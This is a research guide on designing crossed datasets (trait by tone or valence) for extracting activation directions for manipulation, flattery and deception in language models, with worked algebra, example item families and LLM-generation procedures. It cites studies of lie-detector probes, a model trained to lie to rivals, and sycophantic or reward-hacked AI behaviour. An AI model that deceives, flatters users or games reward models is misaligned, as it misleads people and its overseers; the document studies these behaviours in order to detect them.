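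Lu then tested the pooled correct-minus-wrong directions on answers where correctness and endorsement conflicted. The measure was AUC, here the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer that the model endorsed scores above a randomly chosen correct answer that it rejected, with 0.5 meaning chance. In all eight tests, directions from one subject applied to the other gave AUCs above chance, from 0.567 to 0.874. The directions tracked whether the model endorsed its answer rather than whether the answer was correct, although Lu had not used the endorsement labels to build them.

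Weighting the cells equally did not produce a good correctness direction either. The balanced correctness directions had AUCs of 0.167 to 0.441 when applied to the other subject, so they ranked the conflicting answers backward. The balanced endorsement directions had AUCs of 0.572 to 0.928. The correctness direction ranked the answers backward in seven of eight cases even on held-out questions from the same subject.

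The cell-mean model suggests why. The average of correct but rejected answers minus the average of wrong but endorsed ones is 2a − 2b. Scoring this difference with the balanced direction 2a gives

2a·(2a − 2b) = 4(|a|² − a·b)

This is negative whenever a·b is larger than |a|², which can happen if the effect of endorsement is large and points partly in the same direction as the effect of correctness. It can't happen in the worked example because a and b are orthogonal there. Balanced cells remove the valence that comes from an uneven choice of examples, but they don't remove any overlap between the two effects. Researchers can try to project out that overlap when they test the direction.

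Lu's data are weaker evidence than minimal pairs would be, because Lu measured endorsement and did not assign it. Answers that a model rejects probably differ from those it endorses in other ways too, such as familiarity. Lu did adjust for the answers' length and likelihood, and the endorsement directions still transferred better than the correctness directions.

### What the interaction means for "the" trait direction

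Manipulation may take different forms in the two tones. A warm manipulator might use charm and a cold one threats, and the model may represent the two differently. The change that manipulation makes at one level of tone is a simple effect:

warm manipulators − kind truth-tellers = 2a + 2c

hostile manipulators − blunt truth-tellers = 2a − 2c

The main effect, 2a, is the average of the two simple effects. If c is orthogonal to a and half as long, the simple effects have a cosine of (1 − 0.25)/(1 + 0.25) = 0.60 with each other and 0.89 with a. Calling 2a the manipulation direction is then a fair approximation, but steering with it will produce an error. Adding 2a to a kind truth-teller gives m + a + b − c, while the warm manipulator is at m + a + b + c. The error, 2c, is almost half as long as the change needed.

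The dot product of the simple effects is 4(|a|² − |c|²), whatever the angle between a and c. It is zero when the two vectors are equally long and negative when c is longer. When it is negative, manipulation moves the activations in largely opposite ways in warm and cold texts, and the claim that the model has one manipulation direction is hard to defend. The main effect can even be zero, as in another of Lane's invented examples, where one factor raises the outcome from 7 to 14 at one level of the other factor and lowers it from 9 to 2 at the other.

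Interactions this large do occur in language models. Shu (2026), in *Shared relations, specific choices*, gave three small models pairs of facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue", and varied the two colors independently. At the middle layers, the simple effects of a color had cosines of about −0.3 in GPT-2 Small, −0.8 in Qwen2.5-1.5B and −0.6 in Llama-3.2-1B. The same measurement on a grammar task, which varied whether nouns were singular or plural, gave cosines of 0.59 to 0.98. The color task practically requires an interaction, since the model has to keep track of who has which color. Manipulation and tone may well behave more like the grammar task, but we would have to measure them to know.

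Shu also reports the interaction as a share, |c|²/(|a|² + |b|² + |c|²). For the color task, it rose from 9–22% in early layers to 49–82% in middle layers. This share can be misleadingly small when valence is strong. If a, b and c have lengths 1, 2 and 0.5, the share is under 5%, although the cosine between the simple effects is only 0.60. That cosine is a better guide to whether one direction is enough.

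Work on truth and negation shows that a main effect can remain useful despite a large interaction. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, Vicidomini (2026) wrote each fact in four forms for Qwen2.5-1.5B: true and false, with and without "not". The truth directions from affirmative and negated sentences had a cosine of −0.415. The affirmative direction separated true from false affirmative sentences with an AUC of 0.981, but its AUC on negated sentences was 0.079, meaning it usually scored false sentences above true ones. The direction from both kinds of sentence combined reached an AUC of 0.954 on negated sentences.

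The algebra explains this result. Scoring the simple effects with a gives 2|a|² + 2a·c and 2|a|² − 2a·c. Both are positive if a and c are close to orthogonal, however long c is. Success at both levels of tone is therefore good evidence that 2a can detect manipulation, but it doesn't show that the interaction is small.

A large interaction also affects the choice of extraction method. Vicidomini pooled affirmative and negated pairs and found that the dominant direction of their differences had a cosine of 0.959 with the interaction direction and 0.157 with the general truth direction. Methods of this kind, including uncentered principal component analysis, give a direction closer to whichever of a and c is longer. Taking the difference in means cancels c in a balanced set, however long c is.

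The balance between a and c also changes with depth, as *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* showed for truth and negation. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the crossover came at about layer 12, where the negation-dependent and general directions each explained about 0.33 of the truth-related variance. From layer 4 to layer 10, a probe trained on simple affirmative statements ranked negated ones almost perfectly backward, but it worked well on them in the middle layers. A claim that a model has one direction for a trait should therefore specify the layers it covers.

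### Adding a neutral tone

With only warm and cold texts, researchers have to assume that anything between them falls on a straight line. NIST's *Response surface designs*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards institute, explains that middle points can reveal a curve and that measuring a simple one takes at least three levels. NIST also notes that giving every factor three levels quickly increases the number of runs, but here only valence needs a third level. Adding neutral versions with and without manipulation brings the total to six cells.

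Let k(t) be the average activation of the neutral texts minus the midpoint of the warm and cold ones, calculated separately for texts with manipulation (t = +1) and without it (t = −1). The effect of manipulation in neutral texts is then

μ(+1, 0) − μ(−1, 0) = 2a + k(+1) − k(−1)

If warm and cold texts both contain emotional words that neutral texts lack, k will not be zero. This doesn't distort the trait direction if k is the same with and without manipulation. If the two values differ, the effect of manipulation in neutral texts differs from the average of its effects in warm and cold texts, and a direction computed from the four original cells may work poorly on neutral texts.

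Some evidence suggests that language models process positive and negative valence at different layers. In *Negative Before Positive*, Venkatesh (2026) compared sentences about being accepted into or rejected from a PhD program with a neutral sentence about receiving an email. He copied activations from each emotional sentence into the run on the neutral one, one layer at a time, and measured the effect on the next word. In three small models, the layer with the largest effect was typically 53% to 66% of the way through the network for good news and 14% to 27% for bad news.

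These sentences vary the outcome rather than the tone, and the location of a peak doesn't show the angle between two directions. The scoring was also lopsided, because its positive words included "congratulations" and "thrilled" while most of its negative words were flat ones like "okay" and "noted". Still, the result is a reason to calculate warm minus neutral and neutral minus cold separately before treating tone as a single line.

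Neutral texts are also not a substitute for texts at one end of the scale. *The Geometry of Conceptors in Neural-Activation Spaces* compares directions built from opposite poles, such as positive and negative sentiment, with directions built from one pole and a neutral reference. Across five models, adding the opposite-pole direction shifted a score for the positive pole by 0.294 on average, while adding the neutral-reference direction at equal strength shifted it by 0.055. The paper also points out that the average activation of the neutral texts need not be zero, so comparing with neutral texts is not the same as comparing with an absence of content. If researchers cross flattery with warm and neutral tones because cold flattery is doubtful, their b may therefore not describe coldness.

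### When a cell is empty

If nobody can write convincing warm manipulators, only three averages remain, which is too few to determine m, a, b and c. They still give the effect of manipulation in cold texts, 2a − 2c, and the effect of warmth in texts without manipulation, 2b − 2c, but not the effect of manipulation in warm texts.

The usual remedy is to assume that there is no interaction. The University of Toronto's *Analysis of Fractional Factorial Designs* (2018) shows that the missing average can then be calculated from the other three:

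warm manipulators = hostile manipulators + kind truth-tellers − blunt truth-tellers

But filling the gap this way adds no information. The main effect of manipulation reduces to its simple effect in cold texts, which was already observable. If the interaction is not zero, the calculated average differs from the real one by 4c, and the error can't be detected from the three remaining cells. *Empty Cells*, a section of SAS for Linear Models, notes that no statistical package has a single best solution for such data. It is safer to report 2a − 2c as a direction for cold manipulation and claim nothing about warm manipulation.

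If two cells are empty, the result depends on which two. With only cold texts, the direction is still 2a − 2c, and tone doesn't confound it. With only hostile manipulators and kind truth-tellers, it is 2a − 2b again.

Researchers may leave cells empty deliberately when they cross a trait with two kinds of valence, since deception, tone and moral judgment together make eight cells. A tempting shortcut is to write four of them:

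| | Tone | Moral judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive | Warm | Approved |
| Deceptive | Cold | Condemned |
| Truthful | Warm | Condemned |
| Truthful | Cold | Approved |

Deceptive and truthful texts are now equally often warm and equally often approved, so neither tone nor moral judgment alone confounds the trait contrast, but their interaction does. The tone matches the morality of the act in every deceptive text and conflicts with it in every truthful one. A direction from this set could therefore represent that mismatch instead of deception, and distinguishing the two would require texts from the other four cells.

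## Writing the four versions of an item

An item family has one version of a scenario for each cell. The first example below crosses manipulation with tone and follows the specification above.

### The lease family

Every version begins with the same scene:

> Ruth and Owen have shared a flat for two years and get on well. Their lease is ending, and the new one costs 10% more. It is the 3rd, and the agent has given them until the 30th to decide. Ruth wants to stay near her work and can't afford the flat alone. She writes to Owen:

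| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | I've really loved living with you, and I'd like you to renew with me. The rent is going up 10%, and I can't cover it alone. The agent needs an answer tonight, so there's no time to look at other places. Can you let me know? | I'm not sentimental about living with you, but I'd like you to renew with me. The rent is going up 10%, and I can't cover it alone. The agent needs an answer tonight, so there's no time to look at other places. Can you let me know? |
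| Honest | I've really loved living with you, and I'd like you to renew with me. The rent is going up 10%, and I can't cover it alone. The agent needs an answer by the 30th, so there's time to look at other places. Can you let me know? | I'm not sentimental about living with you, but I'd like you to renew with me. The rent is going up 10%, and I can't cover it alone. The agent needs an answer by the 30th, so there's time to look at other places. Can you let me know? |

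The messages are 46 to 48 words long, and only the third sentence determines the trait. The manipulative Ruth invents a deadline so that Owen won't look elsewhere, and the pressure would disappear if he learned the real date. The messages don't show which deadline is real, so the model has to read the scene too.

The opening clause sets the tone, and the request, "I'd like you to renew with me", is the same in all four versions. A more obvious cold version, "You need to renew", would turn the request into an order, and readers might find Ruth controlling even when she is honest. The two get on well in the scene so that the warm opening is believable.

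All four versions mention the rent increase. If the manipulator left it out, only the honest texts would mention a cost, and a direction computed from the set could partly represent talk of money. All four also end with the same question, so researchers can compare activations on identical words, although the earlier text will still affect those activations.

The third sentence does affect valence, though not tone. Having no time to look around is worse news than having time, so the manipulative versions describe a slightly less pleasant and more urgent situation. A second family can reverse this. Suppose the agent has refused to replace an old boiler. The manipulative Ruth writes that the agent "has agreed to replace the boiler, so heating will cost less", and the honest Ruth writes that the agent "has refused to replace the boiler, so heating will cost the same". Here the manipulative version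 contains the better news. If half the families use lies that make things sound worse and half use lies that make them sound better, the difference should roughly cancel. Using several kinds of lie also makes it less likely that the direction represents only false deadlines.

The opening clause can also change how manipulative the message seems, because some readers will feel "I've really loved living with you" as pressure. If it adds equal pressure to both warm versions, it distorts the tone direction (2b) but not the manipulation direction (2a). If the affection seems calculating only when the message also contains the lie, the effect becomes part of the interaction.

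### Flattery in warm, neutral and cold wording

For flattery, the trait is praising something more than the speaker thinks it deserves. Here is a scene for a second family:

> Marc edits a magazine. Lena has sent him a draft article. He thinks it is timely but much too weak to publish. He writes back:

| | Flattering | Not flattering |
|---|---|---|
| Warm | It was lovely to hear from you, Lena. The article is publishable. | It was lovely to hear from you, Lena. The article is timely. |
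| Neutral | I've read your draft, Lena. The article is publishable. | I've read your draft, Lena. The article is timely. |
| Cold | I've read your draft, Lena, since you kept asking. The article is publishable. | I've read your draft, Lena, since you kept asking. The article is timely. |

The flattering versions differ from the others by one word, and both the word and its replacement are positive. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) similarly compares an AI that affirms users' views with an impartial one, because an AI that challenged users might have effects of its own. The match isn't perfect, because Marc keeps his main criticism to himself in the "timely" versions, and some readers may find that evasive.

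The warmth is in the greeting, not the verdict, because an opening such as "What a wonderful read!" would make the message both warmer and more flattering. Coldness is harder to add without changing the trait. An annoyed person has little reason to flatter, so readers may take "publishable" in the cold version as grudging but sincere. If they do, it is better to keep only the warm and neutral versions.

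Flattery doesn't need warm words, because praise is an evaluation and a speaker can deliver it in any tone. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong et al., 2026) defines praise as a positive evaluation of a person's attributes, performance or products. "The article is publishable" is praise by this definition. The paper distinguishes such explicit praise from implicit affirmation, which includes validating someone's feelings and accepting their framing of a situation. "I understand why you feel that way" is therefore affirmation rather than praise. Marc could flatter Lena implicitly by asking, "Which issue would you like it in?" The question presupposes that the article is good enough.

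A set should either keep to one of these forms or include both equally in every tone. Vennemeyer and colleagues cite earlier work that separated excessive praise from excessive agreement inside language models, so a direction built from one form of sycophancy may miss another. They also sort praise by its target: the person ("You're brilliant"), the process ("You thought this through carefully") or the outcome ("That's a strong argument"). In the four models they tested, most excessive praise was for outcomes, so a set full of compliments on people's intelligence would poorly represent what models do.

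The style of flattery can also affect valence. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. People tended to view excitement favorably and obsequiousness unfavorably, while results for uncritical agreement were mixed. If the flattery is excited in the warm version and obsequious in the neutral one, the versions differ in the kind of flattery as well as in tone.

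### Whether neutral wording keeps the content

Making a text more neutral may remove some of the trait along with the valence. Personality psychologists have tested this on questionnaire items, which people tend to answer partly according to how good the answer makes them look. In *Social desirability in personality inventories*, Bäckström and Björklund (2013) asked psychology students to reword items to sound more neutral, giving them the example of changing "Love to help others" to "Have a need to help others".

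The students produced 607 usable items, and raters judged 288 of them (47%) significantly less desirable than the originals. Bäckström and Björklund then drew 99 of the 288 at random for a new questionnaire and report that 93 scored significantly lower than their originals. The 47% figure is a better guide to how often a single attempt succeeds, because those 99 items had already passed a screening.

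The neutral scales kept much of the original content, and their scores correlated at 0.60 to 0.84 with scores on the original scales for the same traits. Scales for different traits became more distinct, with their average correlation falling from 0.27 to 0.09. But all five scales became less reliable, and the items for agreeableness, which covers kindness and cooperation, no longer grouped cleanly. The result for agreeableness fits the earlier finding that trait words include no favorable term for unkindness.

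A later questionnaire gave similar results. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales*, Bäckström and Björklund (2020) had students rate items from 1 (undesirable) to 9 (desirable), with 5 as neutral. Standard items averaged 6.55 and neutral ones 5.67, so the neutral items were a little under half as far from 5. Seventeen of the 20 scales became significantly less desirable.

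Some of the new items also changed meaning. "Avoid contact with others" became "Feel at ease even with being alone", which could describe a sociable person. Needing to help people isn't quite the same as loving to help them. Anyone writing neutral versions should therefore expect to discard many attempts and check after each edit to the tone that the item still describes the same trait.

### Keeping the reply and changing the facts

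Another design keeps the reply the same and changes an earlier fact. "This is publishable" is flattery if Marc thinks the draft is weak and honest praise if he thinks it is strong. The same change works in the lease family, where Ruth's message about tonight's deadline would be honest if the agent really needed an answer tonight.

For each kind of praise, Vennemeyer and colleagues define the excess as

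excess = max(0, P − W)

where P is the amount of praise in the reply and W is the amount the situation warrants. W depends on the quality of the work and on what one would expect from the person. Enthusiastic praise for simple arithmetic is warranted for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. With an identical reply, P is constant and any change in the excess must come from W. This matters because P gives a lot away in ordinary text. On held-out replies, P alone distinguished excessive praise with an AUC of 0.851, and adding W raised this to 0.919.

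Researchers already build honesty directions from identical replies. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) describes a method that attaches the same factual statements to an instruction to behave honestly and to an opposing instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) uses a similar method and reads activations from all but the last five tokens (words or pieces of words) of the reply, so the classifier can't detect whether the statement turned out to be true.

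Identical replies remove all differences in wording, length and tone, but the trait then can't be distinguished from the context. If every reply is "This is publishable", the labels "flattery" and "weak draft" apply to exactly the same texts, and a weak draft is bad news. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, calls this complete agreement between labels perfect aliasing.

In Jayabahu's experiments, a model had to report a secret bit truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Matched prompts differed only in the word "ally" or "rival". With allies, the truth and the required answer were always the same, so a probe trained only on ally prompts could have learned either one. In a version of Gemma-2-9B trained on this task, the ally-only probe ranked the rival prompts almost perfectly backward, with an AUC of 0.006. A probe trained on both kinds of prompt scored 1.000, though it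 also had about twice as many examples.

In another of Jayabahu's tests, which is closer to the draft example, the inserted replies stated no value for the bit, so none was a lie. Probes applied to those replies could still distinguish honest instructions from deceptive ones. A probe that separates identical replies may therefore be detecting traces of the context rather than the trait.

Adding a second reply breaks the link between the trait and the draft's quality:

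| | Marc thinks the draft is weak | Marc thinks the draft is strong |
|---|---|---|
| "This is publishable." | Flattery | Honest praise |
| "This isn't publishable." | Honest criticism | Dishonest criticism |

Researchers can subtract the average of the two honest cells from the average of the two dishonest ones, which cancels out both the verdict and the quality of the draft. But the resulting direction represents dishonesty rather than flattery, because half of the dishonest replies are unjustified criticism.

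A set meant to study flattery itself works better if the changed fact is as bland as possible. Marc could rank Lena's draft in the top tenth of submissions in both versions, while the magazine prints the top fifth in one and only the top twentieth in the other. The draft is equally good in both, and a single word determines whether "This is publishable" is true. The second version still contains some bad news, because the draft will be rejected.

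The model now has to compare two numbers, which may affect the layers where researchers can find the trait. When the bit in Jayabahu's game depended on a comparison of quantities, a probe on Gemma-2-9B stayed at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000. When the prompt stated the bit, a probe could read it by layer 4. A direction from an early layer may therefore miss flattery that the model has to work out.

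### Edits that change too much

Warm wording can come across as sarcasm. In *Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers*, Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026) used a Chinese palace drama to build a benchmark for mock politeness, which is polite in form and hostile in purpose. In one scene, a consort warmly congratulates a newly pregnant rival on conceiving within days. Everyone present knows that the Emperor has scarcely visited the rival, so the remark implies that the child may not be his. The Empress notices the insult, but a less astute consort takes it as sincere congratulations.

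The congratulation contains no rude words, so checking the vocabulary of a warm version won't rule out sarcasm. If the lease scene mentioned a recent quarrel, "I've really loved living with you" could become sarcastic.

The model under study may also interpret such a line differently from human readers. When the benchmark asked models to classify remarks as genuinely polite, mock polite or openly impolite, GPT-6 Astra was right 89.6% of the time and the much smaller Qwen3-8B 32.1%, which is about chance. Answers about a palace drama don't show how Qwen3-8B represents a text message between flatmates. Still, researchers often compute directions in models of about this size, so it is safer to discard a warm version that some readers find sarcastic.

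Blunt wording can turn into hostility, and warm wording can weaken honesty. Both happened in a published four-cell set. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied AI advice about four family disputes. For each dispute, a language model wrote a sycophantic reply that took the person's side and an honest reply that told them they were in the wrong, each in a plain and a friendly style.

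In one dispute, a man announced his wife's pregnancy at a family Christmas, three weeks after his sister-in-law's miscarriage. The plain honest reply calls his actions "poorly thought out" and suggests that such insensitivity is probably why she may not feel close to the family. The friendly honest reply is about a quarter longer. It leaves out that accusation, softens the criticism to "might have felt a bit insensitive", and ends with reassurance. The plain sycophantic reply is also somewhat warm, since it calls the man thoughtful and his news joyous.

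These differences could explain one of the study's results. Among 804 people, the friendly style raised moral trust in the honest adviser by 0.41 points on a scale from 0 to 7. The same estimates imply that it lowered moral trust in the sycophantic adviser by 0.22 points. People may respond differently to friendliness when an adviser disagrees with them, but if the plain honest replies were unusually hostile, making them friendlier would produce much the same pattern.

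Listing each version's claims, and how certain the speaker is of them, will catch many of these faults. For example, "The agent needs an answer by the 30th" is a firmer claim than "I think the agent might want to hear by the 30th or so", and a stronger example of honesty. The blunt versions also shouldn't make accusations that the warm versions don't.

Some pairs change the task as well as the trait. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) computed directions for five traits, using 50 prompt pairs per trait. One formality pair contrasts "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went". These prompts differ in audience, medium and probably length as well as formality. A closer pair would ask for a formal and an informal email to the same manager about the same results.

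### How many families, and how to split them

The number of families a set needs depends on how much the trait contrast varies between them. Suppose the contrast in one family is 2a + e, where e is whatever is peculiar to that family, such as its subject or the kind of lie. If e is typically g times as long as 2a, and its direction varies independently from family to family, the average over n families has a cosine with 2a of about

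1/√(1 + g²/n)

| Families | g = 3 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.92 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.89 |
| 200 | 0.98 | 0.94 |

These values of g are only illustrations. A pilot of about 20 families can show whether g is large. If directions computed from two random halves of the pilot have a low cosine, the set needs more families. Changing the names or the size of the rent rise doesn't create a new family, because e would stay nearly the same.

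Published sets range from four disputes (Cheng and colleagues) to 20 basic scenarios per subject area (Vennemeyer and colleagues) and 50 pairs per trait (Venkatesh and Kurapath). Four is too few to generalize from confidently. Even among those four, people's judgments of who was right differed significantly from one dispute to another. For a single trait, 100 families spread over ten or more settings seems a reasonable target.

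Researchers should keep all versions of a family together when they divide the set into texts for computing a direction and texts for testing it. The warm and cold manipulative messages about the lease have the same third sentence, so if one is used for training and the other for testing, a probe can succeed by detecting that sentence. Splitting a family can also make a probe look worse than it is. If the training texts include both honest messages about the lease but only one manipulative message, the probe may associate leases with honesty and give the other manipulative message too low a score.

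A stricter test holds out whole settings or kinds of manipulation. Because random splits don't show whether a probe works on new templates, Jayabahu trained one on two templates for the comparison task and tested it on two others, where its AUC was 0.93 to 0.98 from layer 28 onward. Kang and colleagues keep their training and hidden test items in separate episodes, although the same characters and setting appear in both. With the lease items, researchers could compute a direction from false deadlines and test it on false promises. With 100 families, they might use 60 to compute the direction, 20 to choose the layer, and 20 for a single final test.

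## Generating the versions with a language model

A set of 100 families with four versions each contains 400 messages, so researchers will usually have a language model, the generator, write most of them. It can play a persona, fill in a template or rewrite an existing text. Rewriting suits a crossed set best, because it can change one factor and leave most of the words alone. The procedure has six steps:

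1. Write a neutral scene with the facts that all versions share, and a plain draft of the message that makes the request but gives no reason for it.
2. In half of the families, have the generator make a warm and a cold version of the draft, then add a false reason to one copy of each and a true reason to another.
3. In the other half, reverse the order by adding the reasons first and setting the tone afterward.
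4. Filter out texts that break the specification.
5. Remove families that nearly duplicate one another.
6. Record every rejected text, with its cell and the reason for rejecting it.

Every version is then two edits away from the draft. The order matters because a later edit can undo part of an earlier one. If adding a false reason also makes the message colder, the coldness stays in the families where tone was edited first, but the later tone edit may remove it in the others. Comparing families edited in each order can therefore show whether the trait edit also changes the tone.

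*How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) describes another way to keep errors from building up. Its generators raised and lowered six rhetorical qualities of scientific papers one at a time, always starting from the same baseline, which gave 12 variants per paper. In a two-by-two set, the generator would have to change both factors in a single step to make the version that differs from the baseline on both. When the study changed all six qualities with a single prompt, this involved rewriting substantial amounts of prose, and minimal pairs need small edits.

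### Personas, templates and rewrites

In the persona route, researchers instruct a model to behave in a certain way, ask it questions and collect the replies. In *Multi-Trait Subspace Steering to Reveal the Dark Side of Human-AI Interaction*, Chia, Wong and Pan (2026) used this method to build directions for eight harmful traits. For each trait, they sampled three replies to each of 40 questions and had GPT-4.1-mini score every reply from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. They then took the difference in means.

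Such replies read naturally, but two replies to the same question can differ in length, claims and advice as well as in the trait. The instructions also tend to combine the trait with good or bad valence. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), a sample instruction for the "evil" trait describes a character who speaks with "quiet malice", while the opposite instruction describes one with "a strong ethical compass". In *Persona Matters* (2026), an instruction for impoliteness is to be "direct and blunt without concern for social niceties or courtesy", so a direction built from it could not separate frankness from rudeness.

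Templates give much closer matches. In *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash list subjects, then inserted each one into a fixed sentence. Each concept had 100 pairs that differed only in the last word, such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad". The researchers read the activations at that word. A direction from such pairs may represent little more than the two words. A lease template with slots for names and dates would also yield only about one family, no matter how many messages it produced.

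Rewriting gives more variety than a template and closer matches than a persona. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), in *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, used it to change only tone. They took 3,667 pairs of user messages and model replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each reply to be warmer while keeping its content. GPT-4o then removed the warmth again to make cold versions. Ibrahim and colleagues checked 100 of the rewritten pairs by hand. Models trained on the warm replies wrote answers about 16% shorter than the original models did, so the warm rewrites may have differed from the originals in more than tone.

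### Instructions for the four cells

The instructions should describe the edit and never name the trait. Words like "evil", "manipulative" and "caring" invite the generator to add everything that usually goes with them. For the lease family, the instructions might be:

| | Warm | Cold |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | "Add a reason about the deadline that contradicts the scene. Make the opening friendly." | "Add a reason about the deadline that contradicts the scene. Make the opening distant." |
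| Honest | "Add a reason about the deadline that matches the scene. Make the opening friendly." | "Add a reason about the deadline that matches the scene. Make the opening distant." |

Only one word changes for each factor. The generator gets the two sentences separately, in the order assigned to the family, along with a shared rule: "Keep all other sentences, add no facts or insults, and do not answer the message." When researchers compute activations, they should give the model under study only the scene and the message, because instructions in the context would affect the activations on the message.

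The shared rule guards against faults found in GPT-4o's rewrites of texts in *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o often answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them, which could easily happen with a message that ends "Can you let me know?" Changing the sentiment sometimes changed the facts, as when vegetables that were "popular choices" became "unpopular choices". Some texts had no clear sentiment to reverse, such as a question about folding clothes to the same size, which became one about making them "annoyingly the same size". Asking for cold flattery may produce equally strained wording.

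### Filtering and counting rejections

A strict filter can remove most of what a generator produces. Wang, Cowley and colleagues (2026), in *AutoLexSteer*, used lists of clue words instead of dialogues. For "bank" and "treasury", both lists include "money" and "finance", but only the first has "teller" and only the second has "bonds". They used the same format for behaviors, including sycophancy and honesty. GPT-4o generated 500 pairs of lists for each contrast, and about 165 remained after four filters:

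- A word check removed pairs with clues that gave away the answer or were too generic, and pairs whose lists differed in length by more than two tokens.
- GPT-4o checked each remaining pair against six yes-or-no criteria, including balance, and removed any that failed one.
- A probe removed pairs that it could not separate from the model's activations with an AUC of at least 0.70.
- A duplicate check merged pairs whose positive lists had a word overlap above 0.85.

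The word check and the model check also suit messages. A script can confirm that the request, the rent increase and the closing question are still there and that the lengths match. A second model can then check whether the stated deadline agrees with the scene and whether the edit added any claims. But the rules need testing on real items. Wang and colleagues had to turn off a rule against near-synonyms for behaviors because it removed legitimate clues such as "truthful" for honesty.

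A crossed set should not use the probe filter. Leftover differences in tone make texts easier to separate, so the filter would tend to keep confounded families and discard balanced ones. The duplicate check also needs changing, because the four versions of a family are supposed to overlap. It should compare families with each other and remove whole families.

Steering with the honesty vector that Wang and colleagues built raised the model's score for honest answers from 0.39 to 1.54, on a scale from 0 to 2, when users made leading claims. But this result can't show whether the honesty clues were also more pleasant than the sycophancy clues, and none of the four filters checked for that.

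A family is complete only if all four versions pass. If each version has an independent 80% chance of passing, 41% of families will be complete, and researchers will need to start about 245 to end up with 100. If the warm manipulative version passes only half the time and the others stay at 80%, they will need about 390. Researchers can detect this imbalance by counting rejections for each cell. The counts should include refusals, since a generator trained to avoid deception may refuse to write false reasons or soften them.

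Retrying only the failed version until one passes selects more heavily in the difficult cell, so the texts that pass there may be unusual in other ways. A fairer method is to generate the same number of attempts for every cell and pick at random among those that pass.

### RATE: comparing rewrites with rewrites

Comparing an original text with its rewrite mixes the intended change with any other changes the rewriting introduces. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) similarly argues, about the finding that training for warmth makes models less accurate, that isolating the effect of warmth requires a control model trained on the same data without the tone rewriting. Ibrahim and colleagues did have a partial control. They trained two models on the cold versions, and these stayed about as accurate as the original models or became more accurate.

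Reber and colleagues developed a correction called the Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator (RATE) for reward models, which rate a reply with a single number that developers use to train language models. RATE is meant to measure how much an attribute, such as length or positive sentiment, changes that number.

In one example, a film review starts with a vowel and is full of typos. The reward model scored it −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. GPT-4o then rewrote the rewrite to start with a vowel again, and the score stayed at −5.6. Comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero, as expected, because neither has typos.

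Let R(y) be the score of text y, and let Re(y, 1) and Re(y, 0) be its rewrites with and without the attribute. For an original that has the attribute, RATE computes

R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for an original that lacks it,

R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0))

Averaging the first difference gives the effect on texts that started with the attribute, and averaging the second gives the effect on texts that started without it. The overall estimate is the average of these two effects, weighted by the number of texts of each kind.

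The errors cancel under two assumptions. One is that the unintended changes follow the same distribution whichever way the generator is rewriting. The other is that the score is a sum of two separate parts:

R = R₁(w, z) + R₂(u)

Here w is the attribute, z stands for features that rewriting never changes, such as the topic, and u stands for features that it may change, such as typos. If the first rewrite has side features u′ and the second has u″, the expected difference for an original with the attribute is

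[R₁(1, z) + average of R₂(u″)] − [R₁(0, z) + average of R₂(u′)] = R₁(1, z) − R₁(0, z)

The R₂ terms cancel because u′ and u″ come from the same distribution. In a comparison with the original, the original's own u would replace one of them, and the terms would generally not cancel. Reber and colleagues prove that, under these assumptions and with bounded scores and independently sampled texts, the estimate is unbiased and its random error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. They present the assumptions as sufficient for the method to work but don't claim that generators always satisfy them.

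Their experiments tested RATE in cases where the true effect was roughly known. As they added more typos to reviews that started with a vowel, the plain comparison of averages and the single-rewrite comparison both showed a growing false effect, while RATE stayed near zero. Another test used about 9,000 reviews to measure the effect of length on a sentiment classifier. They raised the share of positive reviews that were long from 50% to 100% and lowered the share of negative reviews that were long from 50% to zero. The plain comparison changed sharply, the single-rewrite estimate drifted downward, and RATE stayed constant, near zero.

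On real reward models, the plain comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. RATE is also cheap, at about $60 to rewrite 25,000 reviews twice.

The typo experiment is strong evidence that RATE removes errors common to both directions, since GPT-4o fixes typos whichever way it is rewriting. It provides little evidence about errors that depend on the direction. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found such errors when GPT-5-mini added behaviors to replies or removed them. The paper scored each edit from 1 to 10 for making the change and preserving the rest. Direct rewriting averaged 9.38 for adding and 7.97 for removing. Checking whether the edit applied and locating the relevant passages before rewriting raised the averages to 9.60 and 9.32. Scores from a second judging model showed a similar pattern. It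 is therefore worth having the generator mark the words that express a trait before it edits them, though these scores don't measure tone.

### Using RATE on activations

To apply RATE to a trait direction, researchers would replace the score R with the activation vector h and average the differences between rewrites with the trait and rewrites without it. The first assumption stays the same, but the second becomes much stricter. For a reward model, the side changes must have the same average effect on the score in texts with and without the trait. Here, that would have to be true for every entry of the vector, or at least along every direction the researchers plan to use.

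The cell-mean model shows what happens if it fails. Suppose rewriting makes every text warmer by δ, on the scale where cold is −1 and warm is +1. The trait contrast, averaged over both tones, becomes

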